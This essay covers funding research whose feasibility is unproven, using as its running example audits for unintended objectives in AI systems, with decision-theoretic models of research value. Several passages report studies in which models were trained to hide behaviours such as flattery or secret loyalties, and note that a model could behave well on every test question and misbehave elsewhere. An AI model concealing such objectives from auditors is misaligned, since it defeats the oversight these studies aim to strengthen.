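# Whether to Invest in Research on Methods That May Not Be Feasible

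## What does it mean for a method's feasibility to be unproven?

A method's feasibility is unproven when nobody has either built the method or shown it to be impossible. Government agencies, foundations and companies fund research on such methods, for example on fusion power or an open conjecture in mathematics, and must decide how much to spend without knowing whether the research can succeed. Decision theorists, economists of research, philosophers and psychologists have each studied part of that decision.

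A foundation might receive a proposal from researchers who want money to develop an audit that would reveal whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system has an objective its developer did not intend. A developer may train a system to behave well and see it do so, yet still not know whether it has another objective that shows only in circumstances nobody tried. The researchers have ideas but no working audit, and nobody knows whether one can be built. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) made a similar request in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They proposed four levels of assurance for audits of the leading AI companies, called the top two not yet feasible, and urged philanthropists, governments and the companies to fund research that would make them feasible.

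### Evaluations, audits and access

An AI evaluation tests what a system can do or how it tends to behave. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. An audit goes further than an evaluation mostly because it requires judgement. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) write in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that tests produce observations under particular conditions, whereas an auditor must decide whether the evidence is adequate for a stated claim and spell out the limits of that decision. For example, if a test finds that a system answered a thousand questions honestly, the auditor still has to ask whether a system with an unintended objective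 would have answered them differently.

How much an auditor can learn about a system depends on what access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) gives the standard definitions. With black-box access, the auditor can give the system inputs and study its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the system itself, including its weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and its activations (the intermediate results of its computation), and can train it further. Grey-box access falls between the two. The paper also defines "outside-the-box" access, which is access to information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as code, training data and internal test results.

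These degrees of access affect feasibility. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) ran simulated audits that varied access to the model's interior, data (the number of queries), and computing power (the size of the auditor's own detection model). More of one resource could partly make up for less of another, but how much depended on the task. Data and computing power mattered more than access when the auditor had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups. Access was decisive when the auditor had to catch a developer who passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. So the foundation cannot sensibly ask whether an audit for unintended objectives is feasible until someone has specified what the auditor may look at, since an audit that is hopeless from outputs alone might work from activations.

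### Four situations behind one word

Suppose an adviser tells the foundation that the audit is infeasible. The adviser could mean that somebody has proved it impossible, that it would cost too much, that it would come too late, or that nobody has managed it yet. The right response differs in each case, but people who call something infeasible often do not say which they mean.

In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky (2008), who helped to found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates two meanings of "impossible": a "mathematical proof of impossibility conditional on specified axioms" and "I can't see any way to do that." His example of the first is perpetual motion, since people understand gears well enough to prove that no arrangement of them, under known physics, will run forever. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes both meanings at the start of an argument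 that nobody can fully control a sufficiently advanced AI. Davis, in *Impossibility*, further separates what logic rules out, such as a square circle, from what physical law rules out.

For the foundation's audit, a proof would have to state what counts as an audit and what counts as success. A very simple one is available. Let the auditor have black-box access and a finite number of questions, and demand certainty. For any system that behaves well throughout the audit, one can describe another that gives exactly the same answers to every question asked and misbehaves on a question the auditor left out. No auditor restricted in this way can tell the two apart, so certainty is out of reach. The argument is sound, and it loses its force as soon as the auditor may inspect the interior or the foundation will settle for a high probability. (What stronger proofs can establish, and whether researchers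 should look for them first, is a separate matter.)

Cost is a different obstacle. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest level, $1 million or more at the next, and several million dollars a year at either of the top two. Some of the techniques they have in mind for the top levels already exist at small scale. For instance, nobody doubts that a zero-knowledge proof can let a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, but it still takes too much computation for practical use at scale. The foundation should also distinguish the cost of finding a method from the cost of using it, because a modest research grant can lead to an audit that no developer could afford to run.

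A method can also arrive after the need for it has passed. In an earlier piece, which Yampolskiy also quotes, Yudkowsky accepted that building a reliably friendly AI might be beyond human ability, but thought it even more likely that the problem was solvable and no one would solve it in time. For an audit, the deadline might be the day a developer hands important decisions to the system being audited. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues gave "possibly early 2027" as the date their second-highest level would be ready and "possibly late 2027" for the highest, in both cases only if significant investment began soon. Whether an audit is ready in time may therefore depend partly on the funder's own decision to invest.

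The remaining situation, in which nobody has yet succeeded, is the most common and the easiest to misread. An experiment on known methods can show what those methods achieve, but it provides little evidence about methods nobody has tried. Goyal and colleagues therefore call the best score that any of their designs reached with given resources a lower bound, because other audit methods might do better with the same resources.

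Still, if able people have searched for years in places where a solution would have been easy to recognise, their failure to find one should somewhat lower the estimated chance that one exists. Yudkowsky's case for optimism rests largely on his report that he had overestimated the difficulty of almost every important problem he took up. One person's recollection is weak support for a general rule, and he adds that his total workload grew as problems moved from his "impossible" list to his "to do" list. In a companion essay, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, he distinguishes between what is truly impossible, what is impossible for humans, and what is impossible for him, and admits that he cannot put a probability on his own success. A funder needs the same distinctions, since an audit that somebody could build may still be beyond the applicants.

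People also conflate the two uses of "impossible" in practice. Yampolskiy sets out to show provable impossibility, but one of his grounds is that nobody has a working control mechanism that would scale to superintelligence, or even an idea for a prototype that might work. That may be true and worrying, but it is a case of "I can't see any way to do that" and adds nothing to a proof.

### Feasibility and difficulty

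Feasibility is a yes-or-no question of whether any method exists that would do the job to the stated standard, in time and at an acceptable cost. Difficulty is the total amount of resources needed to solve a feasible problem. A funder can be unsure about one but not the other. For example, everyone may agree that a large piece of software can be written but disagree by a factor of ten about its cost. Conversely, a mathematician may not know whether a certain formula exists but know that a month of computer search would settle it.

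The foundation faces both kinds of doubt at once, and the evidence may not show which one is warranted. If the researchers come back after three years without an audit, the problem may be harder than they thought, or such an audit may be impossible. More money would help only in the first case. *On Doing the Impossible* describes the temptation to blur the two by responding to "I don't know how to solve this" with an imagined enormous effort. It gives the example of a mailing list contributor who claimed that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars. A figure like that sounds like an estimate of difficulty, but it shows only that the speaker sees no way to solve the problem.

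Once a funder fixes a budget and a deadline, a difficult enough problem becomes infeasible for that funder, even if it could be solved in principle. Calling the problem infeasible is reasonable, provided the funder also states the budget and deadline.

### Feasible to what standard?

Whether a method has been proven feasible depends on what it is required to do, as fusion shows. Physicists fused atomic nuclei in a laboratory in the 1930s, and the United States released a great deal of energy by fusion with a hydrogen bomb in 1952. In December 2022 scientists at the National Ignition Facility in California obtained 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a target, more than the 2.05 megajoules that the laser light had delivered to it. But the lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the electricity grid, so the facility as a whole fell far short of net power. It is still in doubt whether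 a fusion power station could sell electricity at a competitive price.

The equivalent for audits is the acceptance criterion, which Owotogbe and colleagues define as the condition for deciding whether an observed result reaches the required level. A criterion can require full or partial success. For example, the foundation might want an audit that catches every unintended objective, or only many of them.

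Attempts to find hidden behaviours in language models have already had some success. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to disclose it readily. An AI agent then investigated each model and ended with ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only converse with the model, and in 58.0 per cent when it also had the best additional tool. With that tool, it succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but the tool improved results only modestly on models trained on demonstrations.

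Those figures depend on a lenient criterion. A run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, and allowing only one guess would have given the same rate or a lower one. Every model in the collection also had something to find, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm over a harmless system. A stricter funder could consider the audit unproven on the same evidence.

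An audit can also succeed partially by answering only part of the question. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on training language models to report their own hidden objectives, distinguishes classifying a model as having a misaligned objective from eliciting what that objective is. An audit that did only the first would give a developer reason to hold a system back but little idea of what to repair.

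The value of a partial success depends on its use. If one system in ten has an unintended objective, and a finished audit catches six in ten of these objectives without ever raising a false alarm, then a clean result lowers the chance that a system has one from 10 per cent to about 4. A developer choosing which systems to examine further would find that useful, but a government deciding whether to let a system run a power grid unsupervised might find 4 per cent intolerable. Yampolskiy holds that partial control is likely to be insufficient in most cases, but his argument concerns superintelligence and the survival of humanity, and it does not apply to every audit.

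### The terms of the decision

Once the foundation has set a standard, three ideas from economics and decision theory can help it weigh the proposal. The first is the expected value of a grant, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the foundation gives the audit a 5% chance of working, and values a working audit at $200 million and a failed one at nothing, the expected value is $10 million.

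Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same money, people and time. At the rough prices Brundage and colleagues give, a $3 million research grant would pay for five to ten audits at their lowest level, which auditors can already do.

Counterfactual value is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. If an AI company would have developed the same audit two years later at its own expense, the foundation's money buys two years of earlier use, and the calculation should count the value of those two years instead of the full $200 million.

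## How can the value of such research be calculated?

The simplest calculation sets two choices against two states of the world. The foundation can fund the audit research or decline, and the audit is either feasible or infeasible. Suppose for now that the research costs $3 million, that it will succeed if the audit is feasible, and that a working audit is worth $200 million. The foundation then faces these outcomes:

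| | Audit feasible | Audit infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the research | Gain of $197 million | Loss of $3 million |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

If the research costs C, success would bring a benefit of B, and the method has a probability p of being feasible, then the expected net value of funding the research is p(B − C) − (1 − p)C, which simplifies to pB − C. This is positive whenever p is greater than C/B, so C/B is the break-even probability. Here it is 3/200, or 1.5 per cent, so a foundation that thinks the audit has a 5 per cent chance of being feasible should fund it.

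A large enough B makes C/B arbitrarily small, so the formula can seem to justify almost any research with a grand aim. People dispute whether very small probabilities should carry that much weight, but the table also has faults that matter at ordinary probabilities. Its figures are correct only if $3 million is enough to find any feasible audit, the foundation deserves credit for the whole value of an audit that somebody else might have built a little later, and a failed project is worth nothing.

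### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

A grant can be too small to solve even a feasible problem, and often nobody knows how much more money is needed. Cotton-Barratt, then director of research at the charity Giving What We Can, proposed a model for such cases in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He assumes that researchers solve a problem when cumulative spending reaches its difficulty, D, and get nothing before that.

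The model is for problems where people cannot guess even the order of magnitude of D. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30 per cent of the probability. He then spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of D, between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. Under this "log-uniform" distribution, D is as likely to lie between $10 million and $100 million as between $100 million and $1 billion. If the problem is solvable, the chance of having solved it by the time total spending reaches z is

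ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The top line measures how much of the logarithmic range the spending has covered, and the bottom line measures the whole range. Every doubling of total spending therefore adds the same chance of success. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion helps exactly as much as going from $10 million to $20 million, at a hundred times the price. The chance that one more dollar brings success is 1/(z ln(y/x)), which shrinks in proportion to what researchers have already spent.

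Once researchers have spent z without success, they know that D is greater than z. The remaining probability covers only the range from z to y, so the chance that one more dollar brings success becomes 1/(z ln(y/z)). Counterintuitively, this is slightly higher than the figure before the failure, because the calculation assumes that a solution exists and the failure leaves less of the range to search. Researchers who doubt that assumption must also lower the probability of feasibility after the failure, which pulls the estimate back down.

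A funder who cannot name an upper bound can use a different distribution. If no scale of difficulty is more natural than any other, the initial probabilities follow a power law, and after z has been spent without success they form a Pareto distribution. The chance that the next dollar brings success is then α/z, where α describes how quickly very large difficulties become improbable. The funder now needs α instead of y, and Cotton-Barratt hopes to estimate it from a broad class of solved problems. Such a collection would leave out unsolved problems, so it would tend to make new problems look easier than they are.

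Both distributions describe problems that can be solved with enough money, but no amount D is enough to solve an infeasible problem. The chance of success is therefore the probability that the problem is solvable at all, multiplied by the chance of reaching D if it is. In a companion piece, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a perpetual motion machine, for which the first probability is so small that the project isn't worth funding under any assumption about difficulty. Multiplying by this probability reduces the expected gain but not the cost, which the funder pays in full whether or not the problem is solvable.

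### A worked example

Suppose a funder initially gives a method a 0.4 probability of being feasible. If it is feasible, the total cost of developing it follows a log-uniform distribution between $10 million and $10 billion. Researchers have spent $100 million without success. Should the funder pay for another $100 million of research?

The spending so far has covered one of the three tenfold increases between $10 million and $10 billion, so a feasible method had a one in three chance of appearing by now. The probability that the method is feasible but has not yet appeared was 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.267, and the probability that it is infeasible was 0.6. These are the only two possibilities left, so the updated probability of feasibility is 0.267/(0.267 + 0.6), or about 0.31.

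If the method is feasible, the next $100 million takes total spending from $100 million to $200 million, and the probability of success in that interval is ln 2/ln 100, or about 0.15. Multiplying this by 0.31, the probability that the method is feasible, gives an overall probability of success of about 4.6 per cent. The spending is worthwhile if success is worth more than $100 million divided by 0.046, or about $2.2 billion.

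Someone who had used the first table, with a feasibility of 0.31 and a cost of $100 million, would have set the bar at about $325 million. That is nearly seven times too low, because the table equates feasibility with success. The bar also rises as spending continues:

| Total spent before, without success | Probability of feasibility | Chance of success in the next $100 million | Value of success needed to break even |
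|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 13.3% | $750 million |
| $100 million | 31% | 4.6% | $2.2 billion |
| $200 million | 27% | 2.8% | $3.5 billion |
| $300 million | 25% | 2.1% | $4.8 billion |

Most of the rise comes from the difficulty, since each additional $100 million is a smaller fraction of the amount already spent. The probability that the method is feasible falls slowly because the funder should expect failure at these levels of spending even if the method is feasible. Turning these figures into a rule for when to stop is a further problem.

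Whether extra spending is worthwhile also depends on the amount. The first dollar after $100 million brings a higher return than the last dollar before $200 million, and it breaks even if success is worth about $1.5 billion. If success is worth $1.8 billion, some extra spending is justified, but less than the full additional $100 million.

### Solutions that would have come anyway

All these thresholds compare having a solution with never having one, so they ignore the possibility that the problem would be solved later without the grant. For problems whose solutions keep producing benefits, Cotton-Barratt assumes that a grant normally only brings the solution forward. He allows exceptions, such as breaking a cipher to read a single message when nobody expects to need the technique again.

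Whether other funders would eventually find the same solution can reverse a decision. If a solution in the worked example is worth $100 million a year, and future benefits are discounted at 3 per cent a year, having it for ever is worth about $3.3 billion. A 4.6 per cent chance of it is then worth about $154 million, so spending the next $100 million looks worthwhile. But if other funders would have found the same solution five years later, success is worth only five years of benefits, or about $460 million. The same chance of success is then worth about $21 million, which is less than the $100 million spent.

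That second figure is somewhat harsh, since it counts only the chance that this particular $100 million finishes the job. In the threshold model, money that fails also brings the total nearer to D and leaves less for later funders to do. Cotton-Barratt includes this effect by assuming that other people's budgets will not change in response to the grant. If a solution would have arrived in a year when the field spends R dollars, an extra dollar today brings it forward by 1/R of a year. He further assumes that spending on the problem grows steadily and that the present value of a year's benefit stays the same whenever the year falls. The expected benefit of an extra dollar is then roughly

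pB / (R ln(y/z))

Here B is the benefit per year, R is the field's current annual spending, and p is the probability of success by the time total spending has grown from z to y.

Cotton-Barratt applies the formula to fusion, assuming annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion and a 50 per cent chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. On these assumptions, each extra dollar brings about $22 of benefit to society. He offers this as a reason for a more careful calculation with better numbers. Caution is warranted because the result is proportional to B, the annual benefit. If fusion power were worth a tenth as much each year, the return would fall to about $2.

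The money that other funders save also has some value, but he finds that counting it would rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two. The assumption that other funders will not react to a grant is less secure, because a grant may persuade them that the problem deserves attention or lead them to leave it to the foundation.

If the foundation is the only possible funder, it can either pay now or keep the money for a year, earn interest and pay then. In the worked example, with $100 million spent and interest at 3 per cent, paying for a little more research now is better than waiting if a solution would be worth more than about $45 million a year.

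In *How valuable is medical research?*, Dalton applied the same reasoning to a whole field. He estimated that medical research uses $600 billion of resources a year and yields about 2 million quality-adjusted life years, each equivalent to one year of life in full health. Because others would have made the same discoveries later, he assumed that the benefit shrinks at the rate research spending grows, about 3 per cent a year. This makes it equivalent to 33 years of benefits, whereas the gain would recur every year forever if nobody else would have made the discoveries. The research then cost about $8,500 per life year, with a rough range of $2,000 to $36,000. By his account, Britain's National Health Service typically accepts treatments at up to around $50,000 per life year, so the research looked worthwhile even after the correction.

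Historical evidence partly supports the idea that discoveries would have been made anyway. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) studied 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced earlier work, grouped those that displaced the same predecessor, and found that breakthroughs tend to be made more than once. Alonzo Church, for instance, reworked Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of formal proof in 1936, and Alan Turing did so by another route in 1937. The paper concludes that funding affects how and when breakthroughs happen, but not whether they do.

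A funder of unproven methods should not rely too heavily on that conclusion. The study covers only breakthroughs that occurred, so it leaves out problems that nobody solved. It also gives no general estimate of how much later someone else would have made each discovery, and that delay determines the value of a grant. A delay of one year, as between Church and Turing, would make most grants look like poor investments, while a delay of thirty years would bring the result close to that of the original calculation.

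### Partial success and useful failure

If a project can partly succeed, its expected value has to include the partial successes. Suppose the $3 million audit project has a 5 per cent chance of producing the full audit, worth $200 million, and a further 20 per cent chance of producing one that catches only some unintended objectives, worth $10 million. Including the partial audit raises the expected value from $10 million to $12 million. If everyone who would use the audit needs the full version, the partial one is worth nothing and the expected value stays at $10 million.

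Cotton-Barratt argues that in a research field with many problems of different sizes, total benefits should rise roughly with the logarithm of total spending. Each doubling of spending then yields roughly the same benefit, as in the single-problem model, but the benefit comes as a stream of smaller results. A funder can expect the same average return with much less risk of getting nothing.

A failed project also has value if its result changes what somebody does next. If that value is N, the break-even probability becomes (C − N)/(B − N), which is lower than C/B whenever the project costs less than success is worth. For example, if a clear report of failure has a 50 per cent chance of stopping another group from spending $2 million on the same work, N is $1 million, and the foundation's break-even probability falls from 1.5 per cent to about 1.0 per cent.

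Some failures are much more informative than others. In the worked example, spending a second $100 million without success lowers the probability of feasibility only from 31 to 27 per cent, which would change few people's plans. A much cheaper experiment that shows why an approach cannot work might lead everyone to drop it. So N depends on how well the researchers design the project to explain a failure, and on whether they publish the result.

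Firms have reasons not to publish their failures. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) models two firms that choose between a risky line of research and a safer one. A firm gains when its competitor works in the wrong direction, so it keeps its dead ends secret and the competitor pays to find them again. This secrecy also leads firms to abandon the risky line too early. The paper describes a central scheme that rewards firms for sharing what they know promptly. A foundation can get part of the same benefit more simply, by requiring its grantees to publish their failures.

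It is hard to estimate how much money is wasted when failures go unpublished. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate by Iain Chalmers and Paul Glasziou that 85 per cent of research investment is avoidably wasted, and identifies neglect of earlier evidence, including unpublished negative results, as a main cause. But the 85 per cent covers waste of every kind, so it should not be used as the value of publishing failures. The paper also points out that people read too slowly to have recorded and searched failures on a large scale. A report of a failure can prevent others from repeating the work only if they find it.

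### Peirce's economy of research

A project can pass its break-even test and still be a poor choice if another would do more with the same money. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce worked out a formal answer to this problem in his *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research* (1879), written for the United States Coast Survey. In *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, Wible (1994) suggests that the Note may have been the earliest modern scientific work in economics, based on Peirce's method of argument, his graphs and his use of a ratio of marginal utilities. That is a bold claim, since Carl Menger and Stanley Jevons had introduced marginal analysis to economics less than a decade earlier (Mapping Ignorance, *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)*, 2013).

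Peirce measured the state of knowledge on a question by its probable error, the margin that the true error has an even chance of exceeding. Research reduces the probable error, and each reduction has a utility and a cost. He called the ratio of utility to cost the "economic urgency" of the question. A funder should begin with the most urgent question and continue until its urgency falls to that of the next, then work on both so that their urgencies stay equal, and add other questions in the same way. Once the urgencies are equal, moving a dollar from one question to another can no longer increase the total utility.

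Urgency falls because early work is cheap and valuable while later work is expensive and adds little. Peirce's illustration was chemistry, where William Wollaston had once made major discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, and a thousand well-equipped chemists could no longer match them. In his formula, with r for the probable error, urgency is proportional to

r⁴ / √(a + r²)

where a is a constant. It is also proportional to the specific value of the answer and inversely proportional to the specific cost of the work. When r is large the expression behaves like r³, and when r is small it behaves like r⁴. Doubling the value of an answer therefore doubles the urgency, but doubling the error multiplies it by between 8 and 16. Peirce concluded that new money should mainly go to new fields, where ignorance is greatest.

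Peirce applied the theory to his own measurements of gravity, which used a pendulum that could swing from either end, and calculated how to divide the observing time between the two positions. The example suits the theory well because more swings always reduce the error. An unproven method may yield nothing however much is spent on it, and the 1879 formula doesn't account for that possibility. A funder can still use the rule of equal urgency after multiplying each project's gain by its probability of success, as Cotton-Barratt does.

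In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce called the likelihoods that people attach to untested hypotheses mostly subjective, and advised researchers to test first whatever they could test with little effort, even if it seemed much less likely. Calculation often supports this advice. A two-day test with a 5 per cent chance of success offers 2.5 per cent per day, whereas a thirty-day test with a 40 per cent chance offers about 1.3 per cent. Peirce made an exception for extreme cases where the improbability was objective and well supported, and would say "I haven't time to make gold" to a man who claimed that he could turn lead into gold.

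### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody observes the bounds x and y, so a funder has to choose them. Changing the assumptions of the worked example one at a time shows which choices matter:

| Changed assumption | Feasibility after $100 million without success | Chance of success in the next $100 million | Value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 4.6% | $2.2 billion |
| Upper bound of $1 billion | 25% | 7.5% | $1.3 billion |
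| Upper bound of $100 billion | 33% | 3.3% | $3.0 billion |
| Lower bound of $1 million | 25% | 3.8% | $2.7 billion |
| Lower bound of $500 million | 40% | 0 | No value is enough |
| Initial feasibility of 0.1 | 7% | 1.0% | $9.6 billion |

Moving the upper bound by a factor of a hundred changes the chance of success by little more than a factor of two. This agrees with Cotton-Barratt's argument that wrong guesses about difficulty have a limited effect because the estimate depends on their logarithm. He thinks his assumptions together usually introduce an error of no more than a factor of two or three. But the logarithm doesn't limit the error from misjudging feasibility, nor does it help if the lower bound exceeds the money on offer. The next $100 million then cannot succeed by itself, and its only value is in bringing a later success nearer. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges the problem and adds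 a correction factor for whether success is plausible at the present stage, which the funder must again supply by judgement.

The single threshold also describes some work poorly. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it, yet raising the total from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because any solution required making and distributing billions of doses. Doubling from $100 billion to $200 billion would have achieved much more. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the opposite case of a pile of rubbish in a garden, where each dollar removes about as much as the last. Even for true research problems, money is an imperfect measure of effort, since twice the budget rarely buys twice as many equally able researchers.

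Some forecasters count years of effort instead of dollars. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates when developers will build artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human-level abilities. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains that Davidson treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses a probability f of success in the first year and a number v, the "virtual successes", which controls how fast failures lower the estimate. After n failed years, the estimated chance of success in the next year is v/(n + v/f). Setting v to 1 and f to one half gives Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for estimating such chances. Davidson found that this rule had severe problems when applied directly to AI.

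For large n, his formula comes close to v/n, which has the same form as the Pareto model's α/z, so a funder who switches between them mostly replaces one hard-to-justify number with another. The basic rule also implies that success will come eventually, so anyone who uses it for a method that may be infeasible still has to multiply the result by the probability that the method is feasible.

A more serious fault is that the basic calculation considers only whether the research has failed so far. Suppose two teams have each spent $100 million, and one has a prototype that works on small cases while the other has nothing. The calculation gives both the same 4.6 per cent chance of success with the next $100 million. The funder can correct this by estimating how much more likely the prototype would be if the method were feasible than if it were not. If it would be three times as likely, the odds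 of feasibility triple, which raises the probability of feasibility from 31 to 57 per cent. The first team's chance of success then rises to about 8.6 per cent, and the value needed to break even falls to about $1.2 billion.

The factor of three is a judgement, and visible progress can mislead. Cotton-Barratt notes that one part of a problem may contain nearly all the difficulty, so solving the other parts barely helps. If the prototype works on small cases because they avoid the hard part, it would have been almost as likely to work even if the method were infeasible, so the probability should stay close to 31 per cent.

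## Does a small cost set against a large possible gain settle the matter?

People often defend research on an unproven method without estimating its chance of success. They argue that a failed search costs little, whereas a missed method could cost a great deal. Written out in steps, this asymmetry argument is:

1. If the funder searches and finds nothing, it loses a small, bounded sum.
2. If a search would find a method and nobody searches, the world loses a great deal.
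3. Success is not negligibly likely.
4. Therefore, the funder should pay for the search.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises. Suppose the foundation has $3 million and receives two proposals that each need all of it, one for the audit and one for a new antibiotic. The premises could be true of both, so the argument implies that the foundation should fund both, but it can afford only one.

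The argument is valid only if we add that no other use of the same resources is better and that the search does no harm beyond its cost. It also needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty, usually that the funder should take the option with the highest expected value. Without such a rule, a cautious funder could accept every premise and still decline to fund the search.

The third premise also needs a number. The chance of success must at least exceed the break-even probability, which was 1.5 per cent for the audit. If the best other use of the same resources would produce benefits worth A, and the method would be worth B, the chance must exceed A/B. For example, if the foundation could get $8 million of benefits by spending its $3 million on ordinary audits, research towards the audit worth $200 million would need more than a 4 per cent chance of success. A 3 per cent chance would be too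 low, even though most people would not call it negligible.

After spending $3 million without success, the researchers can ask for another $3 million, and every premise may still be true of the new request, including the first, that the loss is bounded. A funder who accepts the argument each time can lose any amount. The total loss is bounded only if the funder sets a limit on total spending and keeps to it.

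### Paying for vaccine factories before the vaccines work

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a group of economists made an unusually detailed version of the argument. Manufacturers normally wait for a vaccine to pass its trials before they expand production, because they lose the investment if it fails. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) calculated how much factory capacity governments should buy while the trials were still running. Governments would lose their money on every candidate that failed, but would get the successful ones sooner, by three months in the main calculation.

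To succeed, a candidate had to pass its trials and quickly reach large-scale production. The economists estimated the chance of this by multiplying four probabilities. The first, 0.9, was the probability that nothing about the virus would defeat every vaccine. The second, for the general technology, was 0.8 if it was well established, 0.6 if it used RNA and 0.4 if it used DNA. The third, for the particular version of the technology, was 0.8. The fourth, for the individual candidate, ranged from 0.14 before human trials to 0.5 in the final phase. The result is about 29 per cent for a vaccine in final trials that used well-established technology, 22 per cent for an RNA vaccine at the same stage, and 4 per cent for a DNA vaccine not yet tested in people.

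If the capacity to make one course of vaccine a year cost $10, the best plan for the world was to buy capacity for 2.3 billion courses a month. The economists expected more than three quarters of that capacity to go to candidates that would fail. The plan would cost $37 per person, or about $275 billion in total, and bring an expected benefit of $137 per person. The total cost was small only in comparison with the gain.

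Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, explain why the gain was so large. They assumed that the pandemic did $1 trillion of harm a month, twice the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate of lost economic output, to allow for damage to health and education. On that assumption, capacity for 3 billion vaccine courses a year was worth $17.4 trillion, or more than $5,800 per course. Capacity for another billion courses a year would be worth $576 to $989 per course, depending on how soon it was ready, which was still far above the $6 to $40 per course that governments were paying. Someone deciding whether to buy more should use this lower range, because the $5,800 is an average that includes the very valuable first doses.

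Governments bought less than the economists recommended. One of the economists wrote in *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, that the group had advised high-income countries to invest $100 billion or more and had met "sticker shock" everywhere. A later post on the blog, *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), put the amount spent on vaccines at perhaps $20 billion. In early 2021, Ahuja and colleagues projected that their plan would have finished vaccinating the world by October 2021 instead of June 2022, with extra benefits of $1.14 trillion.

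By then, only one heavily funded candidate had definitely failed. Several had succeeded, including RNA vaccines, and Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been luck or that they may have set the probabilities of success too low. When they halved each candidate's own chance of failure, the best amount for high-income countries to buy fell from 1.4 billion to 1.1 billion courses a month, because those countries needed fewer spares.

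The calculation supports the asymmetry argument well because it included the missing comparisons. It counted only the benefit of getting vaccines earlier, and it added capacity only while the extra benefit covered the extra cost. The results also differed by buyer. Low-income countries would spend only 26 cents per person, partly because the value of a life in the model is proportional to a country's income. A funder who valued lives equally would spend more on those countries.

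The foundation has much less evidence than the economists had. They could consult the records of earlier vaccines, and they were estimating the cost of fairly familiar kinds of factories. Nobody has comparable grounds for assigning a 0.9 probability that an audit for unintended objectives is possible. The economists also warn that with research and development, it is harder to estimate costs and to judge whom to fund than it is with capacity.

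### When nobody knows how well the money will work

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, considered a case with even less evidence about what spending would achieve. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, began with the roughly $10 million at which United States agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and nobody knows how to buy that. Jones therefore modelled the risk that remains after spending an amount x as

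δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk of extinction without any spending, φ is the fraction of it that unlimited spending could remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes that fraction. In his main example, δ₀ is 1 per cent and φ is one half. He chooses α so that spending a whole year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable risk. The danger arrives after ten years.

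The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. This calculation counts only the interests of people already alive. The best amount falls to 7.2 per cent if a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, or to 8.3 per cent if people instead value their lives at $5 million.

The best amount can also be zero. Jones derives an approximate condition for this:

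ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main example, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the spending is five times less effective, the left side falls to 0.6, and the best policy is to spend nothing.

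Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges he had chosen. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was zero in 33.1 per cent of the runs. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he recommended spending at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year in the United States.

Two of his ranges strongly affect the result. He let the risk vary evenly between 0 and 2 per cent, and when he raised the upper limit to 10 per cent, the average best spending rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP. He also let the effectiveness ξ vary evenly between 0 and 0.99. Experts have offered estimates of the risk, but Jones cites no measurement of how much of it spending a year's GDP would remove. His range for ξ also gives almost no weight to the possibility that spending achieves nothing, which is the main worry about an unproven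 method.

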